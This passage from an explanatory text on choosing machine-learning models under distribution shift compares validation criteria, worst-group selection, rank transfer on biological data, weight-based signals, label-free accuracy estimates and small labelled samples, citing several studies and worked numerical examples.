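A useful rule also has to beat a random pick. Suppose three models have accuracies of 80%, 76% and 70% on the deployment data. A rule that selects the second model has a regret of 4 points. A random pick has an average regret of 4.7 points, so the rule is only slightly better than chance.

### Three criteria for data from several sources

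Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared selection rules with DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers hid one domain at a time, trained models on the others with 20 random settings per training algorithm, and chose among the settings by three criteria:

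- **Training-domain validation:** hold out part of every training domain, pool these parts, and take the model with the highest accuracy on the pool.
- **Leave-one-domain-out:** train with each setting several times, omitting a different training domain each time. Take the setting with the highest average accuracy on the omitted domains and retrain with it on all of them.
- **Test-domain validation:** take the model with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the hidden domain.

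Training-domain validation is ordinary held-out accuracy, and it assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes only that the new domain differs from the training domains in the way they differ from each other. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call test-domain validation an "oracle" and reject it as a fair way to benchmark algorithms for unseen domains, but a developer who can label some deployment data can still choose a model this way.

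The study trained 45,900 networks. The table gives accuracy on the hidden domains for ordinary training, with no special protection against shifts.

| Criterion | All seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Wildlife photographs | Six datasets without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 52.0% | 47.2% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 34.2% | 46.2% | 68.7% |
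| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 58.5% | 52.7% | 70.7% |

Ordinary validation came within two points of the oracle on average and beat leave-one-domain-out, even though leave-one-domain-out was designed for new domains. Most of its lead over leave-one-domain-out comes from Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. Without that dataset, the two criteria are 0.8 points apart. On the wildlife photographs, selecting models with labels from the new location raised accuracy by 5.5 points.

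The gap to the oracle only approximates regret, because the oracle was limited to the final version of each of the 20 models. It sometimes did slightly worse than ordinary validation. On a dataset of office and household objects, for example, the oracle scored 67.1% and ordinary validation scored 67.5%.

The choice of criterion can also change which training algorithm looks better. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) is meant to ignore features whose link to the label changes between domains. On Colored MNIST, it scored 51.8% with training-domain validation, about the same as ordinary training. With test-domain validation, it scored 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. The search had therefore produced good IRM models, but training-domain validation did not select them. Across all seven datasets, none of the eight special algorithms beat ordinary training by more than one point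 under any criterion. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm for new domains is incomplete unless it comes with a selection rule.

### Choosing by the worst group

A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can divide the validation set into groups and choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. Suppose a hospital tag matches the diagnosis in 900 of 1,000 validation X-rays and does not in the other 100. Model D is right on 873 of the 900 and 40 of the 100, so its overall accuracy is 91.3%. Model E is right on 810 and 85, for an overall accuracy of 89.5%. The developer would choose E despite its lower overall accuracy, because its worst-group accuracy is 85% and D's is 40%. If the tag matches the diagnosis only half the time in use, D will be right on 68.5% of cases and E on 87.5%.

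This rule requires a group label for every validation image. Hospitals usually know which scanner or department an X-ray came from, so those groups are easy to label, but they will have no record of a tag that nobody has noticed. The score is also noisy when the smallest group has few images. An accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 3.6 points on 100 images and 8 points on 20. If the validation set contains no images in which the tag and the diagnosis are mismatched, as when every wolf stands in snow, worst-group accuracy cannot detect the problem.

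DomainBed does not test this rule. It includes Group DRO, a training algorithm that gives more weight to domains with larger errors, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings by average accuracy.

### Rank transfer on biological data

Validation can also fail when nobody suspects a particular shortcut. In biology, developers often want predictions for molecules or proteins unlike any that laboratories have measured. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, trained pools of 48 small neural networks for such tasks, varying size, learning rate and other settings within each pool. They repeated the experiment 20 or 30 times per task with a new pool each time, and every selection rule chose from the same 48 networks. They measured rank transfer as the Spearman correlation between validation error and error on the deployment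 data.

Five tests concerned how easily molecules pass through a layer of intestinal cells and how readily they dissolve in fat. In three of these, the deployment molecules had core structures that were absent from training. Rank transfer ranged from 0.44 to 0.77. If the ranks behave like those of normally distributed scores, between 65% and 79% of pairs of networks kept their order.

Rank transfer was much lower on the other three tasks. The first was to predict how cancer cells respond to drugs that were not in the training data. The second used variants of the enzyme amylase, split between training and deployment by the position of their mutations. In the third, Hydrophobic Core, the networks were trained on the less fit half of a set of protein variants and deployed on the fitter half.

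The table gives the median squared error on deployment data for these three tasks and one of the molecular ones. It excludes networks in which more than half of the units always output zero. Errors are not comparable between rows.

| Task | Rank transfer | Random pick | Lowest validation error | Best in pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat solubility, new core structures | 0.72 | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.477 |
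| Drug response, new drugs | 0.19 | 0.730 | 0.709 | 0.667 |
| Amylase | 0.01 | 2.51 | 2.58 | 1.47 |
| Hydrophobic Core | −0.10 | 23.0 | 22.9 | 20.6 |

On the molecular task, selecting models by validation performance achieved most of the possible improvement over a random pick, even though the deployment molecules were of a new kind. It achieved almost none of the possible improvement on the two protein tasks, although the pools contained clearly better networks.

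On the Hydrophobic Core task, Nagarsekar and colleagues found that the best network in deployment was typically four times as wide as the one chosen by validation, with twice the learning rate and less regularisation. Every deployment variant was fitter than the fittest training variant, so the validation data could not show which networks would extrapolate well. Trying 48 settings instead of 8 improved the chosen network on tasks with good rank transfer, but not on this one.

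Another experiment tested whether harder deployment data changes how models rank. The researchers rearranged the drug data, putting examples that all the networks found hard in the deployment set and easier ones in the validation set. They expected validation to fail, but rank transfer rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one run and 0.71 in another. The hard examples raised every network's error by a similar amount, so the ranking stayed much the same, as it did on the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

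### Signals from the network itself

When validation data are a poor guide, a developer might look for signs of a good model in the network's own weights. One long-standing idea, which Liu and colleagues used to explain their results on language models, is that a network does better on new data if small changes to its weights barely raise its training loss. Nagarsekar and colleagues tested two signals based on this idea:

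- **Top curvature:** how sharply the training loss bends in the direction where it bends most. Mathematically, this is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.
- **Activation score:** the average squared output of the network's hidden units. The researchers average it within each layer and then across layers, and take the highest value over several batches of training examples. It is cheap to compute, and a mathematical bound on curvature in the final layer motivated it.

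The researchers expected these signals to become more useful as rank transfer fell, but they did not. On the molecular tasks, choosing the network with the lowest activation score worked about as well as validation. On Hydrophobic Core, it gave a median error of 22.8, almost the same as validation's 22.9. Choosing the network with the lowest top curvature gave 25.3, worse than a random pick. Among networks of one fixed size on that task, those with sharper curvature did better in deployment.

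The activation score did contain information about generalisation. On the molecular tasks, its correlation with the generalisation gap, which is deployment error minus training error, was between 0.16 and 0.35 after the researchers accounted for learning rate and network size. But a developer needs the lowest deployment error, not the smallest gap, and

deployment error = training error + generalisation gap.

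Suppose one network has a training error of 0.10 and a deployment error of 0.50, and another has a training error of 0.45 and a deployment error of 0.60. Even with a perfect measure of the gap between training and deployment error, choosing the network with the smaller gap would select the second one (0.15 versus 0.40), which has the higher deployment error.

On amylase, choosing by the activation score led to a lower deployment error than choosing by validation in all 20 repetitions, with a median improvement of 1.39. But in the typical chosen network, 99.8% of the hidden units always output zero, so the network gave almost the same answer for every variant, and a laboratory could not use it to decide which variants to make. Inactive units push the activation score towards zero, which counts as ideal under this rule. The median error, 1.145, was what one would get by always predicting the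 training average. That was close to the best error in the pool because none of the networks predicted well.

Once the researchers excluded networks with mostly inactive units, the improvement shrank to 0.36 and was no longer statistically significant. They chose this exclusion rule after seeing the result, and it left a median of only 11 of the 48 networks. They recommend checking for collapsed networks whenever a selection rule favors low activity or low curvature.

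Combining the activation score with validation error was no safer. After the exclusions, the combination significantly improved the choice on one of the four main tasks, by a median of only 0.0004. On Hydrophobic Core it raised the error by a median of 0.59. Picking the smallest network did better than validation on that task, but apparently by luck, since the best networks were larger and the smallest ones happened to have more suitable values for the other settings.

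All of these networks were small and trained from scratch, and their accuracy on the molecular tasks was well below the best published results. The study therefore doesn't rule out that such signals could help with large pretrained models.

### Validation data closer to the target

Another option is to keep choosing by validation error but collect validation data that are more like the deployment data. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, tested how much this matters as the training set grows. They used eight large data tables for tasks such as predicting flight delays and cooking times, with training sets from 10,000 to around ten million rows. Most of the test data came from a later period than the training data. They compared choosing models on validation data drawn like the training data with choosing them on validation data closer to the test conditions.

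The two kinds of validation data usually led to similar results with small training sets, but the results began to diverge at about a million rows. On weather, flight delays and cooking times, neural networks chosen on ordinary validation data kept improving on ordinary test data but got worse on the later data. Networks chosen on the closer validation data generally held steady or improved. Boosted decision trees had the same problem, but less severely.

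A sweep of 95,700 networks suggests one reason. Ordinary validation increasingly favoured larger networks as the training set grew, but on the later data, most tasks needed only about 100,000 parameters, and larger networks brought little or no consistent gain. Differences in training could not explain the result, because the researchers applied both kinds of validation to the same training runs.

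The closer validation set did not need to be very large. In a further experiment, Rubachev and colleagues made the shift more severe, for example by training only on flights from March to December 2020 and testing on flights from 2024. Increasing the closer validation set from 5,000 to 40,000 rows made little difference to the chosen networks. The researchers also gave the same rows to a pretrained model as extra examples to learn from. This improved the model's predictions, but the predictions still got worse as they added more of the older data. Rows from the target period may therefore be worth keeping for selection even when they could be used for training.

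A shifted validation set can also be a worse guide than an ordinary one. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) studied whether image models can recognise new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a shape and a size that each appeared in training but never together. When they used ordinary validation to choose which saved version of the network to keep from each training run, test accuracy was 9.26 points below that of the best version. The shortfall was 9.97 points when they instead validated on one combination left out of training.

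Accuracy on one combination may be a poor guide to accuracy on the others. On I-RAVEN, a dataset of simple geometric shapes, one standard network was right on 79% of images with the left-out validation combination but on only 38% of images with the test combinations. The 0.7-point difference between the two rules is also small compared with what both missed.

The comparison was between versions of one network. The study's results on dSprites, another set of simple shapes, suggest a different conclusion for choosing between architectures. Most architectures scored 100% on ordinary validation images, so those scores were no help in choosing between them. Nearly all of these architectures scored close to 0% on both the left-out validation combination and the test combinations. An architecture with a separate network for each attribute averaged 80% on the left-out validation combination and 84%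 on the test combinations. Camposampiero and colleagues did not use the left-out combination to choose between architectures, but they would have picked the right one if they had.

Large differences between kinds of model also appear in work on medical images. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, trained models to outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions, and chose all settings using validation images from the training source. They scored each model's outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with an expert's. Repeating one run with the same settings changed its score on outside images by up to 0.013, so they did not interpret smaller differences between single runs.

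On 54 breast ultrasound images from the training source, a network trained from scratch scored 0.824 and an adapted pretrained model scored 0.803. On images from two other institutions, the network trained from scratch scored lower than the adapted model, by 0.067 and 0.107. Choosing the model with the higher validation score would therefore have led to regret several times the noise at both institutions. The adapted model outperformed both networks trained from scratch on all eight outside test sets, although every image in one of those sets also appears in another.

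Within the adapted model, the choice of settings usually mattered less. In-domain validation had favoured a version with 590,209 trainable parameters. A lighter version, with 51,841, was within 0.013 of it on five of the eight outside sets, ahead by 0.020 and 0.040 on the two breast image sets, and behind by 0.049 on one set of polyps. The lighter version had a slight advantage in this comparison because Kutlusan and Li tuned its learning rate separately for each kind of image.

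### Estimating accuracy without labels

Developers often have plenty of unlabelled data from the setting where a model will be used. Some methods try to estimate each model's accuracy on this data, for example from its confidence. If a model assigns its chosen answers an average probability of 0.88, and those probabilities are reliable, it should be right about 88% of the time. This can work when unfamiliar inputs make a model less confident.

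In a yes/no task, two models' error rates add up to at least the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree on 30% of unlabelled cases, at least one has an error rate of 15% or more, but the disagreement rate alone isn't enough to identify which one.

These methods can fail badly when a model relies on a strong shortcut. In the discussion of statistical theory, Model A's accuracy fell from 95% on validation data to 50% in use, while Model B's stayed at 85%. If A's shortcut looks the same in use, A will still assign its answers a probability of 0.95. The methods will then estimate accuracy at 95% for A and 85% for B, so the developer will choose A.

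A better formula for confidence would not solve this. Suppose two hospitals have identical X-rays, but the tag predicts the disease in only one. Any method that uses only the models and the unlabelled X-rays must give the same estimates for both, even though a different model is better in each hospital. To tell the hospitals apart, the developer needs some labels or outside knowledge about the tag.

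### Labelling a few examples from the place of use

A very small labelled sample is enough to choose between models that differ greatly. If the errors of A and B are independent, B would score higher than A about 99% of the time on a random sample of 20 labelled cases from the setting where the model will be used.

Choosing between models with closer accuracy requires more labels, but a developer needs far fewer if they label only the cases on which the models disagree. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of cases and one is five points more accurate. The more accurate model should be right in about 75% of the disagreements. Under McNemar's test, 16 labelled disagreements with that split are enough for a significant result. A random sample would need about 160 labels to include 16 disagreements. For a one-point lead, the developer would need about 385 labelled disagreements, or a random sample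 of about 3,850 cases.

Active model selection extends the idea of labelling only disagreements to larger pools of models. After each label, an algorithm updates its estimate of which model is best and requests the label that should be most informative. It may use the models' majority answer as a first guess at the missing labels. This saves effort if most of the models are sound, but can mislead the algorithm at first if most of them rely on the same shortcut. Labelling only disagreements also gives no estimate of overall accuracy, so the developer could find the best model in the pool without learning that none is good enough.

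No published trial seems to compare explanations with a small labelled sample from the setting where the model will be used, as ways to choose between models. Ribeiro and colleagues tested model choice with simulated users and with crowd workers, but their trials did not include such a sample as an alternative.

On the web pages, the cleaned version of their newsgroups classifier scored 11.7 points higher than the other. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, a random sample of 100 labelled pages would have favoured the cleaned one about 96% of the time. Labelling a web page as Christian or atheist takes little effort, so explanations would be a better way to choose between the two only if they were very reliable or very quick to read. The case for explanations is stronger where each label requires a biopsy or months of follow-up, or where no data from the place of use exist yet.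 Explanations can also suggest what to repair, as they did when the crowd workers removed the header words, whereas a labelled sample shows only which model does better.
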